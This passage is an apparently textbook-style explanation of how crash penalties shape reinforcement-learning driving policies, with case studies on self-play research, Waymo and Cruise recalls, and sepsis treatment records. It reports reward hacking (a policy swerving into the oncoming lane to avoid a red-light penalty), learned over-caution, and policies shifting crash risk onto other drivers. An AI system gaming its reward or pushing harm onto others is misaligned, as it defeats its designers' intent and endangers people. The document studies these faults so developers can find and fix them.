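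Replaying a real crash is harder, because nobody saved the state of the street. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, explain a mistake that developers can easily make with a video-generating world model. The developers give the model the seconds before the crash and a new path for the car, then treat the resulting video as what would have happened. But if those seconds contain no sign of the pedestrian, the model can generate a plausible street with nobody in it, which makes the fast approach look safe.

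The correct procedure has three steps:

- abduction, which uses the whole recording to work out what was really in the scene, including the pedestrian;
- action, which replaces the car's original movement with the new one;
- prediction, which runs the same scene forward.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in CARLA, where they could run the same scene under both actions and record the true result. Their 186 cases included cars emerging from side streets and vehicles cutting in. A score of 0 means the model's output matched a version of the scene in which the event never happens, and 1 means it matched the true result. Two existing world models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 when given only the earlier seconds of the recording. Their scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 when the researchers also projected images from the rest of the recording into the car's new viewpoint.

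That is a large improvement without retraining, but each prediction covered only one second, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. To replay the whole approach to the van, a model would also have to predict how other people would have reacted to a slower car.

### Dividing blame between road users

A pedestrian who steps out without looking may share responsibility for a crash. Assigning fault by where the vehicles made contact is one way to divide responsibility, and it can stabilize training when many vehicles learn at once. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) assigns fault for each collision by the vehicles' relative positions and reports that this was important for both stability and performance. But the danger may not have started with either vehicle in the collision.

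Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, define responsibility as avoidable risk. Their method trains several cooperating vehicles to merge onto a simulated motorway among human-driven ones. For each possible action, a network generates eight short futures for every affected vehicle and averages the worst two. A vehicle's responsibility is

max(0, risk of its actual action − average risk under a safer reference policy)

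The reference policy starts from the vehicle's usual behavior and makes safer actions more likely. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to hold its speed, with a risk of 2, or slow down, with a risk of 1. With the method's settings, the reference policy slows down 73% of the time and has an average risk of 1.27. Holding speed has a responsibility of 0.73, the amount by which its risk exceeds that average, and slowing down has none because its risk is below the average.

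Under this definition, responsibility doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so the car and the pedestrian can each be responsible for the same collision if either could have prevented it. This is more useful for training than a legal division of blame, because 14 m/s is a bad speed for passing the van even if the pedestrian also made a mistake.

Teng and colleagues compared their division of responsibility with spreading it evenly over all the trained vehicles. In the densest traffic, even spreading cut the average speed from 22 to 14 m/s and the share of successful merges from 31% to 13%. Vehicles that had done nothing wrong apparently learned to slow down as well. The crash rate was 6.7% with even spreading and 4.7% with divided responsibility, a difference within the variation between runs. The gap was clearer in light traffic, at 7% and 2%. These results show that the way blame is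 assigned affects how well the vehicles drive. They are weaker evidence that the method identifies the vehicle responsible. Its futures also extend only five steps, too few to reach an early mistake like the approach to the van.

Working out who influenced whom is hard even in a toy problem. Two drivers may brake together because one reacted to the other, or because both saw the same queue. In one test, vehicle A influenced B, B influenced C, and all three shared a hidden preference. When the direct influence was weak, the method being tested reported a non-existent link from A to C 68% of the time. A simpler version that didn't account for uncertainty about the hidden preference reported it 95% of the time.

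### Perception or planning

The crash could also be a failure to see. Suppose the pedestrian's head was visible through the van's windows for half a second before they stepped out, and the detection software missed it. Replaying the scene with each part corrected shows what either would have changed:

| | Pedestrian detected late | Pedestrian detected 0.5 s sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Approach at 14 m/s | Crash | Stops in 14 m, with 17 m available |
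| Approach at 11 m/s | Stops in 9 m, with 10 m available | Stops easily |

Correcting either part prevents the crash, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it. A developer could reasonably fix both. If faster detection alone had made no difference to the crash, improving the detector would have been the wrong response to this case.

This test requires a point between perception and planning where the developer can insert the pedestrian's true position. A network that goes straight from camera images to a path has no such point. A crash penalty adjusts the whole network, and can teach it to slow in any similar scene rather than to recognise a head behind glass. A developer can still edit the images to make the pedestrian easier to see and check whether the path changes, but the edit may also change other things the network responds to.

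### Choice or chance

The same approach speed would have led to no crash on 999 of 1,000 passes, so judging the decision by its result mixes the quality of the choice with luck. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to separate the two by replaying a drive with one action changed and the same random events. Any difference in return then comes from the changed action.

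Using the same random events in each replay also makes small effects measurable. Slowing from 14 to 11 m/s for 50 metres adds about one second to a drive. That second is hard to detect if traffic lights make separate drives vary by 20 seconds, but two replays with identical lights are enough to measure it.

Replaying only crashes would exaggerate the danger, though, as adversarial traffic does. The pedestrian appears in every replay, so slowing down looks worth 100 points, when averaged over all passes it is worth 0.1. A replay can show whether slowing would have prevented this crash, but replayed crashes need the same kind of weighting as adversarial traffic before they can be used to decide whether the policy should slow for the next van.

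### When only records exist

Doctors can't repeat a patient's treatment with a different dose, so a policy for intensive care has to be learned from records of the treatments doctors chose and what happened next. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues trained a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of about 17,000 admissions. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. It received a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

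Three days of treatment involve only 18 such decisions, so with γ = 0.99 the first still carries 84% of the final penalty. Delay matters much less here than in driving. The bigger problem is that doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. These illustrative figures show the effect:

| | Died with treatment | Died without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 100 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
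| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All patients | 41 of 120 (34%) | 26 of 210 (12%) |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, yet treated patients overall die almost three times as often. Severity affects both who gets treated and who dies, which statisticians call confounding. Blaming the treatment for these deaths is the same error as blaming full braking for the crashes that follow it, but here nobody can replay a patient's case to expose the error.

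Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by sorting patients into 750 groups based on 48 recorded measurements and comparing treatments within each group. This works only to the extent that the records include what the doctors were responding to. For example, a doctor may treat a patient more aggressively because the patient looks worse than the blood tests suggest.

The study found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the policy's recommendations. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since those patients may have been easier to treat for reasons not in the records. Gottesman and colleagues, also in 2018, found that policies trained on such records tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had almost no untreated patients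 for comparison, so the algorithm overestimated the value of giving little treatment.

### Dead ends

In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues proposed learning which treatments to avoid instead of which is best. They define a dead end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. A treatment that leads into a dead end deserves blame, and the treatments given afterwards don't, because nothing could have changed the outcome. Their rule for choosing treatments is

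probability of choosing a treatment ≤ 1 − probability that it leads to a dead end

A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end should therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time.

Fatemi and colleagues trained two networks to find dead ends, conditions from which a patient can no longer recover. One network received −1 for a death and the other +1 for a recovery, with no other rewards and no discounting. A forecast near −1 from the first network means that death is almost certain even with the best later treatment, and a forecast near 0 from the second means that recovery is out of reach. Requiring both makes a false alarm less likely. They reported signs of dead ends in real sepsis records, and found that the treatments patients received differed from those the method classified as secure.

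This is a more modest goal than finding the best treatment, and the records suit it better because they contain many examples of bad outcomes. But the records can't prove that a patient was beyond help. If doctors usually withdraw treatment from patients in a certain condition, nearly all of those patients will die, and the networks will classify the condition as a dead end even if some treatment would have worked.

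In 2023, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi extended the method to forecast the range of possible outcomes and judge each treatment by the worst share of them, as CVaR does. They reported that warnings came ten hours earlier on average and detections rose by 20%. Earlier warnings are valuable if doctors can still act on them. But a more pessimistic test also tends to give more warnings overall, and it is impossible to tell from the records which of the flagged patients could have been saved.

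Driving has dead ends too, and a simulator can test for them. A car travelling at 14 m/s with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and no room to steer is in one. Treating every decision after that point as blameless would discard a useful lesson, because the car's nine decisions to brake removed about 70% of its kinetic energy before it hit the pedestrian, even though they couldn't prevent the collision.

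## Unwanted behaviour that crash penalties can teach

A policy that learns to crash less can still learn behaviour its developers didn't want. It may stop for harmless objects, exploit a loophole in a penalty, drive well only among copies of itself, or cause crashes that count as someone else's fault under the scoring rule. A collision count can miss all of these, so testers have to look for each one separately.

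### Avoiding what was once dangerous

Suppose a car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane (the figures are illustrative). Waiting scores 0. Going round scores +1 if it works and −100 if the car hits something, which happens one time in 1,000. Going round is therefore worth about 0.9 points on average, and the car should do it. But suppose the collision happens on the third attempt. The car's average score for going round is now

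(1 + 1 − 100) / 3 ≈ −33

so it waits behind every van from then on, and it gets no further evidence that going round is usually safe.

A learner that avoids an action after one bad result never finds out if the action is usually safe. The opposite error corrects itself. If going round were much more dangerous and the car had been lucky ten times, it would keep doing it and soon crash. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this asymmetry the "hot stove effect" and offered it as a reason why people and organisations seem averse to risk.

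Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose an option less often, rather than never, when they think it is worse. In the example, the car needs 98 more safe passes to bring its average back to zero. If it goes round only one van in 100, it has to meet 9,800 vans to make those passes.

Applying this to driving is an inference from the general theory. The effect should be weaker in simulation, where the algorithm can make the car try actions it rarely chooses without endangering anyone. It should be stronger when the failure signal is a human takeover, because needless takeovers also count as failures.

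In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. In the CARLA simulator, the policies got stuck in 17% of the scenarios. Sometimes the car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming towards it, both braked, and neither moved again. At other times it stopped halfway through a tight turn that it had room to complete. The researchers suspect that it had never encountered such turns in training, so unfamiliarity may explain the stops in turns better than anything it learned from past crashes.

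Hesitant driving isn't necessarily safer either. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained one network to drive in an aggressive, normal or cautious style, depending on its settings. The network collided slightly more often in the cautious style than in the normal one, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic provoking dangerous encounters. Both styles had the same basic collision penalty, but the cautious one had to reach its destination more slowly and lost more points for abrupt movements. The result is therefore evidence about timid driving, not about large crash penalties.

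An over-cautious car stops when nothing is in its way, or is delayed much longer than human drivers are in the same places. To find out whether the car has learned a false lesson, a tester can force it to go round 1,000 simulated vans and compare the average return with the critic's forecast. If the forecast is −33 and the average is 0.9, the policy is avoiding something safe. These forced attempts also supply the missing training data. Lowering the crash penalty would also get the car moving, but it would make the car take more risks everywhere else.

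### Learned caution or faulty perception

Real self-driving cars also brake for no good reason. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes sudden stops for debris that wasn't there. It also reports that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that self-driving cars often stop dangerously for harmless objects at the roadside. Tesla faced a four-year federal investigation into "phantom braking".

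Public reports like these rarely show the cause. If a car stops beside a rubbish bin on the pavement, its sensors may have wrongly placed the bin in the road, or they may have located it correctly and the policy overestimated the danger. The stop may also have had nothing to do with the bin, since contractors for the robotaxi company Zoox said that its software sometimes shut down and stopped the car. Of these causes, only overestimating the danger could have been learned from a crash penalty, and it could also come from a rule an engineer wrote by hand.

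A developer with the car's logs can test whether perception or planning caused the braking by replaying the scene with the bin in its true position, as with the pedestrian behind the parked van. If the car still brakes, the developer can move the bin away from the road in small steps to find how far away it must be for the car not to brake.

The two problems need different remedies. If the detector reports objects that don't exist, training the policy to brake less for them will also make it brake less for real ones.

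### When engineers hold back the brakes

Uber's engineers faced this problem before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

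IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software kept changing its classification of the woman, and each time it treated her as a new object and lost track of where she had been heading. It therefore didn't predict a collision until about a second before impact. A feature called "action suppression" then held back any planned braking for one second while the system alerted the safety driver. Uber's engineers had added the feature to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

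In an earlier statement quoted by KQED, the investigators gave some different details. They said that emergency braking was off whenever the computer was driving, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. In both accounts, engineers chose to limit braking, so the limit was not something the car learned from a crash penalty.

Losing a second of braking matters even when a collision is unavoidable. In the earlier example of the pedestrian behind the parked van, just under a second of full braking removed about 70% of the car's kinetic energy.

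A reward can similarly discourage a learned policy from braking hard. With the settings Sisask and colleagues used for testing, their reward deducts 0.01 points for every tenth of a second the car brakes harder than 3 m/s². A full stop from 14 m/s takes 3.5 seconds at the simulator's maximum braking, so the car loses 0.35 points, compared with 2.4 for a collision at that speed. On those two figures alone, braking fully is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is above about 15%. The true threshold is lower, because a collision also ends the drive and the car loses the points it would have earned later.

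The sign of this fault is a long delay between detecting a real hazard and braking for it. Testers should report late and missed braking alongside false alarms, because a developer can reduce either problem by making the other worse. The better remedy for false alarms is to improve the detection that causes them. A developer who adds a comfort penalty can also waive it when a collision is close.

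### Finding a way round the penalty

Sisask and colleagues found that their policy had learned to run red lights without being penalised. Their simulator represents each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the reward deducts up to 1 point when a car crosses a red line. The car could go around the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the reward's designers didn't intend.

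The reward only weakly discouraged driving against the direction of the lane. At the strongest setting the deduction was about 0.025 points per step, so a two-second detour would lose about 0.5 points, half the penalty for crossing the line.

The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% of them to this trick. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, but CARLA still counted a violation because the car hadn't fully entered the junction. Most of the recorded violations therefore came from a difference between two definitions of running a red light. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system whose approach the researchers followed, had very few such violations with a seemingly similar reward, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

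The car lacked an incentive to obey stop signs. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from the much more common give-way signs, so the researchers set no penalty for crossing either kind of line. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, no other vehicle was present or the car had no need to give way to one. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

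The reward also included nothing about giving way to pedestrians. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped for them in 39% of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove over it in front of them in 15%, and drove over it behind them in 71%. Passing just behind someone avoids a collision penalty but would frighten most pedestrians.

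Testers can find such faults by scoring the policy with rules that differ from the training reward, as CARLA's rules did here, and then watching the violations. They can also hide a signal and check whether the driving changes. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines in 63 junction scenes, the policy gave way differently in only one, so they had no evidence that it used the lines.

The traffic-light loophole looks easy to close, since the researchers could penalise driving through the junction on red in any lane. A reward for giving way is harder to write because they have no general algorithm for deciding whether a car has given way. Each term added to the reward can also create another loophole, as when CARLA policies sat through green lights to collect Roach's points for waiting at red ones.

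### Driving well only among copies

The 63 junction scenes also show that self-play can teach conventions that human drivers don't share. Each scene had one car on the main road and one on a side road, both driven by copies of the same policy. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. This works when both cars expect it, but a human on the main road expects to go first, so a trained car that pulled out of the side road could cause a crash.

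Distelzweig and colleagues measured this weakness on a larger scale. They trained a policy among copies of itself for 100 billion steps, then tested it in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings with different kinds of traffic.

| Other traffic | At-fault collisions | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Simple rules for following a lane and keeping a gap | 4.0% | 80.2% |
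| A network that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The last row probably overstates the problem, because replayed drivers can't react to the car. In the same replayed traffic, a rule-based planner was at fault in only 3.1% of scenes, but it reached its destination in about a fifth of them, so it had fewer chances to crash. The other rows are better evidence because the vehicles in them did react, and the policy was still at fault eight or nine times as often as it was among copies of itself.

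A larger penalty didn't solve this. The policy in the table lost 0.5 points for a collision, plus an amount that depended on its speed. A second version lost 3 points plus the same speed-based amount, and also had reward terms for comfort and lane keeping. The gap between its results among copies of itself and its results in rule-based traffic was even wider. More training didn't steadily reduce the gap for either version. This makes sense because a crash penalty affects learning only when crashes happen in training, and policies that have adapted to each other rarely crash.

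A collision rate that rises sharply in traffic the policy hasn't trained with is a sign that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. One remedy is to vary the drivers during training. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random collision penalty, so some cars put avoiding collisions above everything else and others almost ignored them. Cars with a penalty setting below 0.1, the lowest tenth of the range, were involved in 49% of the collisions, so the training traffic included reckless drivers. Even so, the researchers concluded that their policies still relied too heavily on cooperation from other vehicles.

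Distelzweig and colleagues instead combined their policy with the rule-based planner. The planner drives until all 15 of its candidate paths would collide, leave the road or make no progress. The learned policy then proposes its eight most likely actions, and the system simulates each for one second before choosing one. This reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5% in rule-based traffic, but only from 21.2% to 14.6% in replayed traffic.

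### Adding a little human driving

Human recordings can also provide customs that self-play doesn't. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small network to imitate between ten minutes and 30 hours of human driving. They froze it and used it as an "anchor" while a new policy learned by self-play. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The algorithm also added a penalty for driving differently from the anchor:

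penalty = 0.075 × Σ h(a) ln(h(a) / π(a))

Here h(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy give to action a. Suppose the anchor gives 80% to waiting at a junction and 20% to going. A policy that gives 10% to waiting and 90% to going gets a penalty of about 0.10, while one that gives 60% to waiting gets only about 0.007. The policy can still depart from human habits when the extra reward outweighs the penalty, which matters because the anchors drove badly.

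The table gives the results among replayed human drivers in scenes the policies hadn't trained on.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Anchoring the policies to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. For comparison, an imitation network trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The anchored policies kept larger gaps and gave way more at junctions. They took an average of 6.4 seconds to complete a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the policy without an anchor. That policy rushed because discounting makes an early reward worth more.

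Using more than 30 minutes of data didn't help much. The differences in at-fault collisions between 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are within the margin of error. A score for how closely the driving resembled human driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and didn't improve with more. Every anchored policy also left the road more often than the policy without an anchor.

The 200 hardest scenes, those with the most crossing paths, remained difficult. With replayed drivers, the at-fault rate in these scenes was 4.9% without an anchor and between 2.1% and 2.8% with at least 30 minutes of data. When the other cars followed simple rules instead, the three-hour anchor made almost no difference, with a rate of 3.6% with it and 3.8% without it.

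Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the anchor limits how humanlike the driving becomes. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger imitation model as the anchor, one that could see the whole scene, and raised a similar realism score from 0.710 to 0.741. Both studies were done entirely in simulation. They support using human data to correct the odd driving conventions that self-play produces, but they don't show that the resulting policies would work well alongside human drivers who can react to them.

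### Leaving the crash to someone else

A penalty that counts only at-fault collisions can reward a car for endangering other people. Suppose a car can save time worth 1 point by cutting into a small gap, but the driver behind then hits it one time in 50. If every collision carries a penalty of 100, cutting in gains 1 point but loses 2 on average, so the car should wait. Under the usual fault rules, though, a car that has finished changing lanes isn't at fault when someone hits it from behind. If the penalty counts only at-fault collisions, the car therefore gains 1 point by cutting in and receives no penalty for the crashes.

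Penalising every collision involving the car solves only part of this problem. If the driver behind swerves to avoid the car and hits a cyclist, neither kind of penalty applies, because the car isn't in the collision.

For fault-only penalties, this is an argument about incentives, not a result from the experiments in this section. Both Distelzweig and colleagues and Sisask and colleagues penalised every vehicle collision in training, whoever was at fault. *RefineDrive* did penalise at-fault collisions, but it trained in replayed traffic, so we can't tell from its scores whether the policy shifted risk onto others.

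In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the ten-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 1.4%, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% because collisions that weren't the car's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. A developer who checked only the at-fault rate would have seen an improvement. Replayed traffic may have caused many of the extra collisions, though.

Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in another simulator, Waymax. In 11% of them, the trained car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or behind. The car did this even though its reward penalised such collisions, so penalising only the crashes it is at fault for could plausibly make this behaviour more common.

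Timid driving can also shift risk onto other vehicles. Distelzweig and colleagues found that all five planners they tested were at fault in collisions more often among cautious vehicles than among aggressive ones. In busy scenes, their self-play policy's at-fault rate was 5.9% among cautious vehicles and 0.9% among aggressive ones. The imitation network's rates were 15.3% and 1.7%. These collisions count as the planner's fault, although the hesitant vehicles may have helped cause them. Part of the difference may also come from the simulator, which removes vehicles once they reach their destinations, so slow vehicles stay in the way for longer.

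If at-fault collisions fall but total collisions don't, the car may have learned to cause crashes that are blamed on other drivers. Other signs of this are increases in rear-end impacts, hard braking by the drivers behind, and collisions between other vehicles shortly after the car has passed. Developers can respond by penalising any danger the car could have avoided creating, including danger to people it never touches. To measure that danger, they need realistic traffic that reacts to the car.

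## Repairing a deployed model and checking the repair

Developers discover some faults only after their cars are carrying passengers. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a freeway lane and into active construction. To repair such a fault, a developer has to change how the cars behave near cones without making their driving worse anywhere else, then check whether the change worked.

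### From a flagged event to a new release

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains how the company deals with poor driving in general. It is Waymo's own description, and outsiders can check very little of it. Waymo divides the work among three AI systems: the Driver, which controls the car; the Simulator, which creates traffic that reacts to the car; and the Critic, which grades the driving. (This Critic reviews stretches of driving, unlike the critic network that forecasts returns during training.)

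For the closed lane, the Critic would search the fleet's logs and flag the seven drives, along with any others in which a car nearly did the same thing. Waymo's later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, adds feedback from riders and local communities as another way to find problems.

Engineers then rebuild the scene in the Simulator and vary it. Waymo can change the weather and time of day with text prompts, and can change what other road users do. Useful variations would include wider gaps between the cones, a missing sign and a lorry hiding the first few cones. Without variation, the policy might learn to avoid only one stretch of freeway.

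Next, Waymo generates better driving for the flagged events, such as merging out of the lane before it closes, and adds it to the Driver's training data. Waymo also trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the post doesn't give the sizes of the rewards and penalties. The model trained this way is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to copy it. The smaller model may not learn the repair, so the final tests need to use that model.

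The new version then drives the flagged scenes again while the Critic checks the result. The new version also needs regression tests, which repeat scenes that the old version handled well. Some of these scenes should resemble the failure but require the opposite response, such as one where a police officer waves traffic between the cones. Waymo releases the new version once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

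Waymo argues that the Driver risks "grading its own homework" without a discerning Critic, but both derive, along with the Simulator, from one large model that Waymo calls its Foundation Model. If that model doesn't recognise an unusual arrangement of cones blocking a lane, the Driver may enter the lane, the Simulator may never generate the arrangement and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Reports from police, riders and road crews don't depend on the model, so they can reveal mistakes that the Critic misses.

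Waymo's cars also have a runtime safety filter, which the company calls a validation layer. It checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A repair can change the learned policy, the validation layer, the map or the places where the cars are allowed to drive.

### What the recall reports record

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the freeway failures began in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes, then restricted it again after the Bay Area events on 18 May. It decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

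Waymo attributed the failures to cars not recognising the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The report doesn't show whether engineers made each change by retraining a network, writing a rule or both.

The June update didn't end the problem. In November 2026 Waymo issued another recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had just barred the cars from its freeways after a series of construction-zone incidents, and Waymo had stopped freeway trips across the country. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on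 the remedy. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The public record doesn't show whether the June update failed, covered too few kinds of closure, or was undone by a later update.

Waymo's repair to how its cars behave around school buses has a similar history. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars stopping for a school bus could start moving again while its red lights were still flashing. It said every affected car had received new software by November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after that date. Waymo replied that it had improved the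 cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if a later update fixed what the first one didn't.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into the water. Waymo responded the same day by using weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads at risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a final one. Restricting where the cars drive is quick and can't damage what the driving policy has learned, but it doesn't make the policy better at handling floods.

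Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had to fix how its cars responded to collisions. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed a recall report with NHTSA that November, covering 950 vehicles. It attributed the second movement to its collision detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still. Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the same situation. Readers can't tell from this statement whether the engineers changed a rule, retrained the part that classifies impacts, or did both.

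The Cruise case exposes a gap in ordinary crash penalties. Most of the training methods described earlier end the episode at impact, so the policy gets no training in what to do afterwards. Even a very large penalty for the impact can't teach it to stay still when a person is under the car. Training would have to continue past the collision and penalise further harm.

### Why one repair undoes another

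Henry Liu's "seesaw problem", in which fixing one fault brings out another, has several causes. In a neural network, the same weights affect the response to many situations. Suppose a tiny policy decides how hard to brake from a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

braking = w₁ × (camera detects something) + w₂ × (lidar finds it solid)

Each input is 0 or 1, and both weights start at 0.5. A pedestrian triggers both inputs, so the car brakes at full strength, 1.0. A cloud of steam triggers only the camera, so the car brakes at 0.5 when it shouldn't brake at all. Training on steam alone lowers the camera's weight, w₁, to 0, which stops the false braking but also halves the braking for pedestrians. Training on both cases would have set w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1, so the car would brake fully for pedestrians and ignore steam.

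Real networks have millions of weights and many more ways to fit both cases, but training optimizes for both only if the data includes both. Researchers call the loss of previously learned behaviour catastrophic forgetting.

A repair can also take the car into situations it hasn't met before. If a car starts slowing down for cones, more drivers will cut in ahead of it, and the old training data may include few such encounters. University of Michigan Engineering quotes Liu as saying that another side of the same problem, or a completely new problem, can appear some time after the training.

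Competing priorities are a third cause. Waymo's cars entered the closed lanes partly because they were avoiding other hazards. The June update gave construction zones more priority, which could make a car accept more risk from debris or a stopped vehicle to stay out of a construction zone. The regression tests should therefore include scenes with both a construction zone and another hazard.

### Forgetting what a crash is like

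A network can also forget what it learned about crashes as the policy improves. Suppose a training algorithm stores the latest million steps of driving, or 1,000 drives of 1,000 steps each. If the policy crashes on 1% of drives, the store holds about ten crashes. Once the policy improves to one crash per 10,000 drives, the store will contain no crashes about 90% of the time. The algorithm then keeps adjusting the network without any examples that would keep its reward forecasts low in situations near a crash. Those forecasts can drift upwards until the policy tries the dangerous action again.

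Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that learners periodically returned to catastrophes in this way, even in toy problems. Their remedy was a second network that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on a separate store of dangerous situations, which the algorithm keeps after the policy has stopped visiting them. The main network forecasts the return from each action, and its training target becomes

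reward + γ × (best forecast for the next situation) − λ × F(next situation)

If λ is 50 and the second network predicts a 20% chance of a crash, the algorithm deducts 10 points before any crash happens. Lipton and colleagues call this deduction "intrinsic fear".

Because this shaping reward isn't derived from a potential function, it can change which policy scores best. The paper proves a limit on how much average return a learner can lose as a result. In its experiments, the learners solved toy problems that the ordinary method could not solve, and they performed better on several Atari games. Both kinds of test are much simpler than traffic, and a store of past crashes can't include kinds of crash that haven't happened yet.

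*Trial without Error* (2017) tested whether a penalty could replace a human overseer. At first, a person blocked every catastrophic action. Later, nobody blocked the learner's actions, but it received a penalty for each catastrophe. The catastrophe rate fell to a low level and stayed there, but it did not reach zero. In the video game Pong, a learner whose catastrophic actions were always blocked still attempted them about once per 100 episodes.

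The researchers checked whether random choices of action explained these attempts. Removing the randomness didn't lower the rate, which fell only when they stopped the network from learning. If driving policies behave similarly, a car whose network stays fixed between releases won't forget in this way on the road. It could forget when the developer retrains the network, so regression tests matter most then.

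### A fear signal that calls for help

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a learned fear signal to decide when an expert should take over during further training. Several networks predict what will happen over the next few steps. The method, called SAGE, combines their forecasts:

fear = β × predicted safety cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

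In an illustrative case with β = 0.5, a predicted cost of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.5, fear is 0.4. The expert takes over if fear exceeds a threshold, which drops when the networks have recently predicted badly. The threshold might be 0.5 on a familiar road, so the policy would keep driving, but 0.3 on an unfamiliar one, where the expert would take over. The policy then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those that the critic rates well above the policy's own. Fear also counts against an action during training, as in the method of Lipton and colleagues.

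Hu and colleagues trained policies on 400 short scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on another 100. They also made adversarial versions, in which other vehicles did things like cutting in sharply. The table gives the collision rates on the test scenes.

| Method | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| Earlier fear-based method | 12.4% | 29.0% |
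| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

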